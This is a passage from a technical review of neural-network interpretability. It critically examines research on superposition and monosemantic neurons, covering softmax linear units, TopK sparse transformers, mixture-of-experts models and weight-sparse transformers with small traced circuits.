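Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this extra compute by fixing a random selection of the weights at zero from the start. Even modest weight sparsity raised the loss so much that a narrower, fully connected layer did better with the same compute. This is probably because the compression spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, so a neuron missing some inputs detects its feature less accurately. The failure may therefore be due more to choosing connections randomly in advance than to weight sparsity in general.

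### Claims that monosemantic features improve performance

Some researchers go further and argue that monosemantic features make models better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained image networks without labels, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their output features. They compared ordinary features with two kinds that are more monosemantic. The first came from non-negative contrastive learning, which trains the network with a ReLU on its output so that features can't go below zero. The second came from a sparse autoencoder, an extra layer trained to rewrite the finished network's features as a few active units. To test robustness, they replaced some of the classifier's training labels with wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

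| Features | Correct labels | 50% wrong labels | 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

With correct labels, the monosemantic features were slightly worse, by 0.1 to 0.6 points here and by up to 1.7 points on a second dataset. They did better when the labels were wrong or when Zhang and colleagues added noise to the images. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on only a tenth of the training images, the non-negative version fitted those images less well but was 3.9 points more accurate on new ones. This advantage shrank as the training set grew. The constraint therefore seems to help by preventing overfitting, which is valuable when data is poor or scarce. These results don't show that sharing neurons between features is wasteful when data is good.

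Their toy experiment supports this reading. They put 40 features into 20 dimensions and trained a classifier to name the strongest feature. The network that shared dimensions did better than the one that didn't when there was no noise, because it retained more features, but it did worse when the labels or inputs were noisy.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with extra ReLUs in the small matrices that fine-tuning adds. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews rose from 92.8% to 94.8%, and a measure of harmful responses fell from 7.9 to 3.5. On a set of general instructions, both differences were small. They measured activation sparsity, the share of activations that were zero (between 37% and 46%), but did not measure whether each unit had one meaning.

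Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* for preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. They added a penalty on correlated activations and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the outputs met criteria such as avoiding toxic language. The penalty raised the scores for all three Llama models on all three datasets, from 44 to 56 in one case but only from 56 to 57 in another.

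However, the link to monosemanticity is weak. Yan and colleagues' main measure is how much the activations for different inputs differ in direction. Rotating all the activations together leaves this measure unchanged, so it can't distinguish a layer of monosemantic neurons from a rotated layer in which every neuron is polysemantic. A second measure, the variance across neurons, does depend on the axes and rose in the deeper layers, but it is a proxy for activation sparsity. They also found that their penalty slowed overfitting, which alone could explain the better scores.

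### The claim that monosemantic neurons hold models back

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) argues for the opposite policy of suppressing monosemantic neurons during training. It suggests that large models perform well partly because they have fewer of these neurons. The evidence comes from neurons for French text in three Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Switching off a French neuron raised the loss mainly on French text, and by less in the larger models.

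This result has a simpler explanation. A larger model may have several neurons that help with French, so losing one matters less, even though none of them is harmful. Yan and colleagues also dispute the premise that monosemanticity declines with model size. By one estimate based on weights and biases, monosemanticity was higher in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model than in the 6.9-billion one, but lower in the 1-billion model than in the 1.4-billion one. GPT-2 models showed no consistent trend either.

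Wang and colleagues look for monosemantic neurons during training by squaring the distance of a neuron's activation from its average and dividing by its variance. The result is high whenever a neuron fires strongly and rarely, so a neuron for five unrelated rare features can pass the test as well as a neuron for one. They report gains on language, image and physics tasks from suppressing the neurons this measure identifies. Since the measure doesn't count features, these gains can't establish that having one feature per neuron was the problem.

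### Testing whether sharing saves anything

One can test whether sharing neurons between features is useful by training a second network of the same size while discouraging sharing, then comparing the two networks' losses on new data. If the second network's loss is the same or lower, sharing saved no capacity. If it is higher, the features may have been sharing because neurons were scarce. Accuracy after training on wrong labels or very little data is not a suitable test, because a constraint that reduces overfitting can raise accuracy in those cases even if it discards useful features.

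A rise in loss after sharing is removed is weaker evidence than no rise, because the method of removing it can itself raise the loss. Strong activation penalties and randomly missing connections both did so in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues. The best estimate of how much loss is due to removing sharing therefore comes from the method that gives the lowest loss while actually removing it. The ordinary network also needs several training runs at different learning rates, since a poor run would make the monosemantic network look better than it is.

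Inspecting neurons can't replace this comparison. Even recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would not show how much the loss depends on those features, though Shi and colleagues regard it as stronger evidence than a list of neuron labels.

The comparison gives a total for the whole network, which may contain both kinds of sharing. A language model probably has more features than neurons, so limiting each neuron to one feature would likely cause some loss overall. But some of its polysemantic neurons may still be accidents of training, and their features could be separated without loss if the model has idle neurons to move them to.

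## Forcing specialised neurons by letting few of them fire

Limiting how many neurons can fire on any one input is one way to discourage them from sharing features. This activation sparsity leaves the connections between neurons dense.

### How a limit on activity encourages specialisation

A layer with four neurons can tell six features apart if only one feature is present at a time. Each feature activates a different pair of neurons, and four neurons form six pairs. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three features.

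If only one neuron can fire at a time, the pairs no longer work, and the layer has only four patterns for six features. Different activation strengths could in principle stand for different features, but features usually vary in strength themselves. The layer must either ignore two features or let them share neurons with others. If features share a neuron, later layers can't tell which one was present. With two more neurons, each feature can have its own neuron.

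The limit on firing therefore has to come with extra neurons. It also has to be tight, because the pairs would still work if two neurons could fire. A limit of eight would be enough to break Adler and Shavit's shared codes, which use about 20 neurons per feature. But most pieces of text contain several features at once, and if the limit is lower than the number of features, the layer has to drop some or use one neuron for a whole combination.

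Limiting how many neurons fire doesn't fully prevent features from sharing one. Two features that rarely occur together and call for similar predictions can use the same neuron with almost no harm to the model's predictions. Researchers therefore still have to check whether each neuron has one meaning.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a soft version of the limit shortly before the group's work on toy models. They replaced the usual GeLU activation in a transformer's neuron layers with

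SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax takes the exponential of each number in the list and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. A neuron with a large input takes most of the total and leaves little for the others.

This favours features that sit on a single neuron. The input (2, 0, 0, 0) comes out as about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which is 71% of its original length. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same length but comes out as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which is 25% of its original length. Spreading a feature over more neurons weakens it further.

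Used alone, the new function made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. To compensate, a model would have to be roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large, if the penalty stays the same as it grows. Some of this loss may be unrelated to sharing. Elhage and colleagues initially suspected that the function also disrupted the scale of the activations and made training harder.

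They fixed the loss by adding a LayerNorm after the function. This standard operation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The models then performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, across a range from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Training slowed by less than 1%. The models did somewhat better than ordinary ones at arithmetic and somewhat worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

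Three members of the team then inspected 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share was 42%, compared with 33% in the ordinary model. That is a difference of about five neurons and could be due to chance. In a 16-layer model, adding LayerNorm without the new function gave about half the improvement.

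The more readable neurons were useful for exploring the models. The team found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. They also saw neurons split as models grew. A neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model corresponded to several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. A wider network may therefore use its extra neurons to make finer distinctions rather than to separate the features it already had.

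### Features hidden by the normalisation

Elhage and colleagues worried that LayerNorm had restored performance by letting features share neurons again. For example, SoLU turns the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), making the second much stronger than the first. But LayerNorm turns both outputs into (1, 1, −1, −1), before any learned rescaling, so the next layer receives them at equal strength.

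A feature spread over many neurons can therefore strongly affect the output while barely showing in the activations the team inspected, which they took before the LayerNorm. One author looked for such features in a neuron for the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples of its activations by whether they fitted this meaning. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which came from after.

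So the equal performance of the normalised models doesn't show that neurons can be limited to one meaning each without hurting performance. Elhage and colleagues took the recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance returned once features could share neurons again. They still considered the function an improvement because it made more features easy to find, but warned that it could give researchers a false sense that they had understood every feature.

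They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability too, because training a model so that each neuron's strong activations have one meaning may just move the other meanings to its weak activations.

### A hard limit in a small language model

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, imposed a hard limit instead. Their neuron layers compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

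where V_in holds the weights into the neurons and V_out the weights out of them. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. No LayerNorm comes between TopK and the output weights, so a neuron outside the top K contributes nothing.

Each model has five layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 256 × M neurons per layer, where M is the width multiplier. The team trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. There was one model for every combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64, doubling each time) and five limits on active neurons (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). Every training run used the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

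Loss fell whenever a layer became wider or more of its neurons could fire. The results roughly follow

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

which accounts for 94% of the variation. Width matters more than activity. To keep the loss constant while lowering K, a designer has to widen the layer in proportion to about the 0.4th power of the reduction. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times the width.

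Korznikov and colleagues chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8 for closer study. In each layer, at most 8 of its 8,192 neurons fire on a given token. To score the neurons, they showed the language model GPT-4o-mini the contexts in which a neuron fired most strongly and asked for a description. GPT-4o-mini then used only this description to predict whether the neuron fired in each of 20 new examples. The neuron fired in half of them, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The score is the average accuracy over 100 random neurons.

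| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width) | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse, M = 32 | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons fire, since widening the dense model eightfold raised its score by only 0.06. The difference between 0.605 and 0.866 is also far larger than the sampling error of about ±0.05.

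The team also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a clear meaning for each. One responds to words for loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. Weak activations seem to fit a single meaning less well. A third neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something beautiful – a rainbow". It also fires, at a tenth of its peak strength, on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". The automated score provides little evidence about such cases because it samples stronger activations more often.

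Small groups of neurons could reproduce many of the model's predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons, with all the others switched off, reproduced 96% of that probability. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

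Some of these circuits only partly explain the model's predictions. Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, but without those three, the model still gives "mirror" about 90% of its original probability, so other neurons evidently do the same job. The team extracted circuits only from the sparse model, so it can't show how much the limit reduced circuit size.

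### The cost of the hard limit

The dense model with M = 4 allows a comparison at matched loss. The figures below follow from the published dimensions and are for one neuron layer, with multiplications counted per token.

| | Dense, M = 4 | Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |
| Weights | 524,288 | 4,194,304 | 8 |
| Multiplications, reading out only active neurons in the sparse model | 524,288 | 2,099,200 | 4 |
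| Multiplications, reading out every neuron | 524,288 | 4,194,304 | 8 |

Even with only eight active neurons, the sparse layer needs four times as much arithmetic as the dense one. The layer must compute every activation before TopK can select the largest, so skipping inactive neurons can reduce only the output half of the work. The factor of four slightly understates the difference, because a dense ReLU layer has inactive neurons too. If a program skipped those as well, and half the dense neurons were inactive on a typical token, the ratio would be 5.3.

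Both models also need attention matrices, usually four of size 256 × 256 per layer. Counting these, the sparse model has 5.7 times as many weights per layer and needs about three times as many multiplications by those weights.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that highly sparse, interpretable transformers "may not need to sacrifice language modelling performance", because strong sparsity needs only moderate extra width. However, their figure of 2.3 times the width is for lowering the limit on active neurons from 64 to 8. The dense model with the same loss can use up to 1,024 neurons at once. Lowering this to 8 is a 128-fold reduction, for which the same exponent gives a factor of about 7, close to the measured 8.

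If the formula extends to larger models, the factor would rise with size. Matching a dense layer of 2,048 neurons with only eight neurons active would take about nine times the width. A designer could slow this growth by letting more neurons fire, but might then lose some of the specialisation. The formula is too rough to confirm the growth, however. For the model with M = 32 and K = 8, it gives a loss of 1.44, while the measured loss is 1.47. This error is more than half the predicted effect of going from 64 active neurons to 8.

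Extra width also becomes harder to use because some neurons stop firing and can no longer learn. Although the team restarted such neurons with random weights every 1,000 steps, 3.5% of all neurons were dead with M = 32 and K = 8, and 22.9% with M = 64 and K = 8. Doubling the width therefore multiplied the number of working neurons by only 1.6. With M = 64 and K = 16, 15.7% were dead.

The claim holds if one compares models at equal loss and accepts eight times as many weights in the neuron layers. At equal width, the sparse model predicts worse than the dense one. The team trained each combination only once, and on children's stories, which use a small vocabulary and few ideas. A model of general text would have many more rare features to separate, so the trade-off could be quite different.

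Korznikov and colleagues support their optimism by citing mixture-of-experts models, which are often 8 to 64 times as wide as ordinary ones without needing proportionally more computation. But unlike a layer with TopK, those models choose a few blocks of neurons before computing any activations.

### Compressing specialised neurons into a dense layer

The same team also tested how well a smaller dense layer could replace the specialised neurons. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to give the same output for the same input as the third of the five layers, which had 8,192 sparse neurons. The dense layer's squared error was 7.8% of the normalised total.

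The two layers were compared by recording each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a typical sparse neuron. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity linked to a typical dense neuron. One dense neuron, for example, was linked to sparse neurons that predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

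These numbers are consistent, because if each of 8,192 sparse neurons involves 20 dense ones, each of the 1,024 dense neurons is involved with 160 sparse ones on average. The result resembles Adler and Shavit's shared codes.

A dense neuron doesn't necessarily have 150 separate meanings, though. The count is based on which neurons are active together, and up to eight sparse neurons fire on each token. A dense neuron that responds to one of them will also seem linked to the others that often accompany it. The same problem affects the team's finding that sparse neurons which often fire together use similar sets of dense neurons. Two neurons that fire on many of the same tokens will have similar averages on those tokens, whatever the dense layer does.

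The weights are more direct evidence of mixing. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the sparse neurons linked to it, counting stronger links more heavily. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to the dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 when the links were randomly shuffled. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Dense neurons are therefore partly blends of specialised ones, as the economic explanation predicts.

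The copy only had to imitate one layer's output, so this experiment doesn't measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The loss-matched dense model gives a better idea of that, because it learned the whole task with 1,024 neurons per layer and predicted equally well.

### Choosing blocks of neurons in advance

A mixture-of-experts layer avoids much of the arithmetic that TopK needs. Its neurons form N experts, and a small network called the router scores each expert for the current token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

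y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight that depends on its score. For experts that the router doesn't select, gᵢ is 0, and the computer can skip them entirely.

The 8,192 neurons of the sparse model above could form 64 experts with 128 neurons each. If the router selected eight experts per token, the layer would do about 541,000 multiplications per token, only 3% more than the dense layer with 1,024 neurons. The mixture would still have eight times the weights, and they would all have to stay in memory.

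This small penalty comes with a much weaker limit on how many neurons can fire, since up to 1,024 could fire on one token, compared with eight under TopK. A mixture restricts which neurons can be active together but doesn't force each expert to use only a few of its neurons. Features that always activate the same expert can still share its neurons, just as in a dense layer.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, introduced in the section on capacity, measured the effect in bottleneck networks. A dense network with 20 dimensions had to reproduce 100 equally important features. The mixtures had the same 20 dimensions in total, divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, while the mixtures stayed closer to one feature per dimension, especially those with many experts.

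The abstract of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* suggests that this could make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". In the paper's experiment, however, the dense network's loss was lower at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixtures used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on each input, so they would probably have done better at equal computation.

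"Monosemantic" also has a different meaning in that work, where it refers to features with little overlap, whether or not they line up with neurons. A mixture could meet this definition even if every neuron responded to several rotated features.

### Neurons in large mixtures of experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) directly examined neurons in 12 large language models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts. The study used 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, with 5,000 tokens for each, half with the concept and half without. It then trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron works about as well as 64, the concept is concentrated on that neuron.

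In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost enough. Dense models did much worse with one neuron but caught up as k increased. The difference appeared in all four categories of concepts and was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Concepts were less concentrated in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

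Total size doesn't seem to explain the result. OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family, both have about 7 billion parameters. Concepts were more concentrated in OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses only 1 billion of its parameters on any token, than in OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

The method may exaggerate the difference, however. For each mixture, Herbst and colleagues tested an expert's neurons only on the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The router had already separated some of the text, which made the neurons' task easier. The researchers also took the best result across all experts and layers. A mixture has many more candidates than a dense model, often with fewer test tokens each, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it should.

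More importantly, the test measures whether one neuron can detect a concept, not whether the neuron responds only to that concept. A neuron that fired on both LaTeX (a typesetting language) and Korean could score perfectly for LaTeX if the test text contained no Korean. The results are therefore good evidence that mixtures spread concepts over fewer neurons, but weaker evidence that those neurons have only one meaning.

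Developers use mixture-of-experts models because they predict better for the same amount of computation, so any gain in interpretability is a by-product. A designer who would have chosen a mixture anyway gets that gain without giving up anything extra. However, a mixture is usually somewhat less accurate than a dense model of the same total size.

### Whether a whole expert has one meaning

Herbst and colleagues also suggest treating each expert as the unit to interpret. There are far fewer experts than neurons, and the router sends each one a limited selection of text. They used a language model to label hundreds of experts and concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than covering broad subjects like biology.

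*RouterInterp* proposes that an expert specialises in a collection of separate, fine-grained features rather than one coherent subject. Routing explanations based on this idea achieved 57% higher detection accuracy on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe the active units of ordinary mixtures as polysemantic.

This is unsurprising given a model's limited capacity. A model has far more features than experts, so giving each expert only one feature would leave most features out. An expert can cover several tasks even if its individual neurons are specialised.

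*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* reports the same result in 100 toy networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly (without substantial overlap), 387 represented one, and 138 represented two. Starting the router with a fixed set of features for each expert reduced the 461 to 335. The features that experts did represent cleanly were usually important ones.

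A mixture of experts could avoid overlap entirely by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur. But with 100 features, three of them present at a time, it would need 161,700 experts.

### Mixtures with hundreds of thousands of experts

A model needs a very large number of experts if each is to have only one meaning. An existing design called PEER gives each expert a single neuron, the smallest size possible. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculated in *MONET* that a million such experts take 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. A language model that used 1.3 billion parameters on each token would need another 103 billion just to store its experts.

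Their own design, Monet, has 262,144 experts per layer but builds them from shared parts. In one version, each layer has 512 sets of input weights and 512 sets of output weights. Expert (i, j) combines the i-th input set with the j-th output set:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where U and V are the weights, b and c are constants, and σ is the activation function. There are 512 × 512 possible combinations, while the number of parameters grows only with 512 + 512. A second version divides each expert into a left and a right half instead.

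Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models based on the LLaMA architecture. All the models were trained on 100 billion tokens, and the Monet models were 8–10% larger. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Dense model | Accuracy | Monet model | Input and output sets | Left and right halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 46.3% | 850 million | 44.6% | 45.3% |
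| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 1.4 billion | 46.3% | 47.8% |
| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 4.1 billion | 50.3% | 51.1% |

The better version of Monet is 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points less accurate than the dense models. With five worked examples, the gap is 0.7 to 1.7 points and is widest for the largest model. For comparison, tripling the size of a dense model raises accuracy by only about 4 points. Interpolating between the dense models suggests that the 4.1-billion-parameter Monet model performs like a dense one with roughly 2.6 to 2.9 billion parameters. The benchmarks are noisy, so this estimate is rough, but it is close to the penalty for softmax linear units without the LayerNorm.

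Monet also loses much of the usual saving in computation. Sending each token to a different selection of 262,144 experts would be slow on current hardware. Monet therefore runs all the shared parts on every token and multiplies the outputs of unselected ones by zero.

The shared parts make it less clear what "monosemantic" means here. Each set of input weights belongs to 512 experts, so the neurons inside it take part in all 512. A pair (i, j) can have a single meaning even if neither of its parts does, just as a pair of neurons identified one feature in the four-neuron example. A person can interpret the router's choices, but the neurons may still be polysemantic.

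Park and colleagues support their claim of specialisation mostly with examples. They label one expert "Chemical Compounds", and it responds to names such as SO₂ and HClO. But it also responds to "Formula F2" in a passage about red algae, so it may partly track letters followed by numbers.

Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, also limited neuron activity inside the experts. Their model, MoE-X, uses experts with ReLU neurons, and its router gives priority to those in which the fewest neurons would fire. This makes a mixture more like the Sparse Transformer, because it encourages individual neurons to stay inactive while still skipping most of the layer.

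MoE-X performed about as well as dense models, or better, on chess and language tasks. Yang and colleagues also report that its units were easier to interpret than those of a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model. But they matched the models by active parameters per token, a count that excludes the weights of experts the router doesn't select. Their dense baseline for language was GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the result doesn't show whether the design would perform as well as a strong modern mixture-of-experts model.

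## Forcing specialised neurons by removing most connections

In the models with few active neurons, each neuron still has a weight to every part of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes this as training a network with many more neurons than usual, but with only a few dozen connections per neuron instead of the usual thousands.

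### How training chooses the connections

The models have a design close to GPT-2's. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code that versions of GPT-4 generated. About 10 billion tokens of this code use especially simple and repetitive idioms, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary code.

At each training step, the optimiser first adjusts all the weights, including those at zero. The training program then keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. A removed connection can return if a later update makes its weight large enough to be kept. Training can therefore search for a useful pattern of connections, which was not possible with the randomly chosen zeros used by Jermyn and colleagues.

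Training begins with all the weights in use. L0, the number of nonzero weights, then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training and stays there. For the largest and sparsest models, a decline over the first 80% worked better. By the end, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The limit on nonzero weights also covers biases and token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The only dense part is a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. Its entries are easy to interpret, and without it the sparse weights would have to store which tokens usually follow which.

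Gao and colleagues also mildly limited activity, letting one in four activations be nonzero. Tightening the limit eventually worsened the tradeoff between loss and interpretability.

### Why a concept ends up on few units

Suppose one neuron writes a concept into the residual stream and ten later neurons read it. If the concept has its own channel, this takes 11 weights. If it is spread over 20 channels, as in Adler and Shavit's codes, it takes 220. A dense model has those weights anyway, so spreading the concept needs no extra weights. Under a fixed L0, the additional 209 weights are no longer available for other concepts.

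Extra neurons and channels, however, do not count toward this limit, because L0 counts only nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues can therefore widen a model while keeping L0 constant, which weakens the main reason for features to share units.

The limit still allows polysemantic neurons. A neuron that serves two features, with one input weight and one output weight for each, uses four weights, the same number as two dedicated neurons. But the shared neuron causes interference, and correcting it takes more weights, as it did in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues. If unused neurons are available, two dedicated neurons give a lower loss for the same number of weights.

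Zero weights also limit interference between units. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short note on the OpenAI project, presents weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights like those Turner and colleagues found in their dense model. But zero weights guarantee only that most pairs of units don't interact directly. They guarantee the same for features only if each unit represents one feature.

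### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues measured the size of the smallest circuit that can do a simple task. This is easier than counting the features on each neuron, which would require a complete list of features. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string, and the only clue is the line that created the variable.

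A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

To find the smallest circuit, Gao and colleagues delete nodes by mean ablation, which freezes a node at its average activation over the training text. The node then passes on no information about the current input. The procedure works as follows:

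1. Each node gets an adjustable number, and the circuit includes the node only if that number is positive.
2. A training run adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to lower the task loss and the number of nodes together. An on–off switch has no useful slope for training to follow, so the run uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
3. A search then finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. A circuit at this loss typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 86%.
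4. Because small circuits are often over- or underconfident, a final adjustment rescales and shifts their output scores.

They repeated this with 256 settings for every combination of model and task, then took the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks.

Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse model with a dense model that had about the same loss on the training text. At any target loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance fell sharply when they froze only the circuits' nodes.

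The factor of 16 probably exaggerates how much more the dense model mixes its features. The procedure removes nodes rather than edges, and in a dense model nearly every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers has an edge. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, even if most of the weights are tiny, but might have only ten or twenty in a sparse one. Counting edges therefore makes the dense model's circuit look much larger, even when both circuits have the same number of nodes.

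Rotation can also inflate the count. A dense model's residual stream has no preferred axes, so a concept with its own direction may still have a component on hundreds of channels. The sparse model has to align its concepts with the channels to use fewer weights. Some of the difference may therefore come from rotation rather than superposition.

### A circuit that closes a string

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe in full has 12 nodes and nine edges. It completes the quotation task almost perfectly.

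When the code contains an opening bracket and a quotation mark, the token embedding writes to one residual channel for a double quote and to a different one for a single quote. Two neurons in the first layer turn these signals into a quote detector, which is positive for both types of quote, and a quote classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. These steps use six of the nine edges.

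An attention head then carries the information to the end of the string. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. This head, in the eleventh layer, uses the quote detector as its key and the quote classifier as its value. Its query is the same positive constant at every token, so it always attends to the opening quote. It copies the classifier's value to the current token, and the sign of the result determines whether the model predicts a double or a single closing quote.

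To check that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value throughout the training text. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

They also examined how the channel that carries the answer behaves on ordinary code, outside the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it is unusually clean, and other nodes in the circuit are less clean.

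Whether even this channel is monosemantic depends on what counts as a feature. It could represent one feature, "type of quotation mark", or two features, "inside double quotes" and "inside single quotes", in opposite directions along one dimension. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in toy networks for features that never occurred together. Sharing a dimension this way saves a channel and causes no interference, so a designer has little reason to prevent it.

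The two neurons and the attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit from these edges without knowing the task. The other 32 edges might belong to other behaviours, though, so studying this task alone can't show everything these units do.

### A circuit that counts brackets

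A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In its simplified form, it has seven nodes and four edges:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels.
2. A head in an early layer adds these together and averages the result over all the tokens so far. More open brackets give a higher average, which stands for the depth of nesting.
3. A later head compares this average with a threshold and predicts a double bracket only if the average is high enough.

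Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues could predict how the model would fail. Two opening brackets among 200 tokens give an average of 0.01, which is lower than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20. As predicted, the full model failed on long nested lists, predicting one bracket instead of two. It also predicted two brackets for a flat list if a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the sparse model probably uses at least part of the same method.

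This circuit was much harder to isolate. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

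A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, copies information twice. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type forward. The attention channels involved have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

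### The trade-off between loss and circuit size

Lowering L0 in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss on the training text. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping L0 fixed reduces both circuit size and loss. Gao and colleagues added the weights by widening the model without adding layers, so each neuron and channel had fewer nonzero weights on average.

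The quadratic network from the section on banning sharing illustrates why width helps. In that network, giving each of 1,000 features its own neuron takes no more nonzero weights than putting ten features on each of 100 neurons, and it brings the loss to zero.

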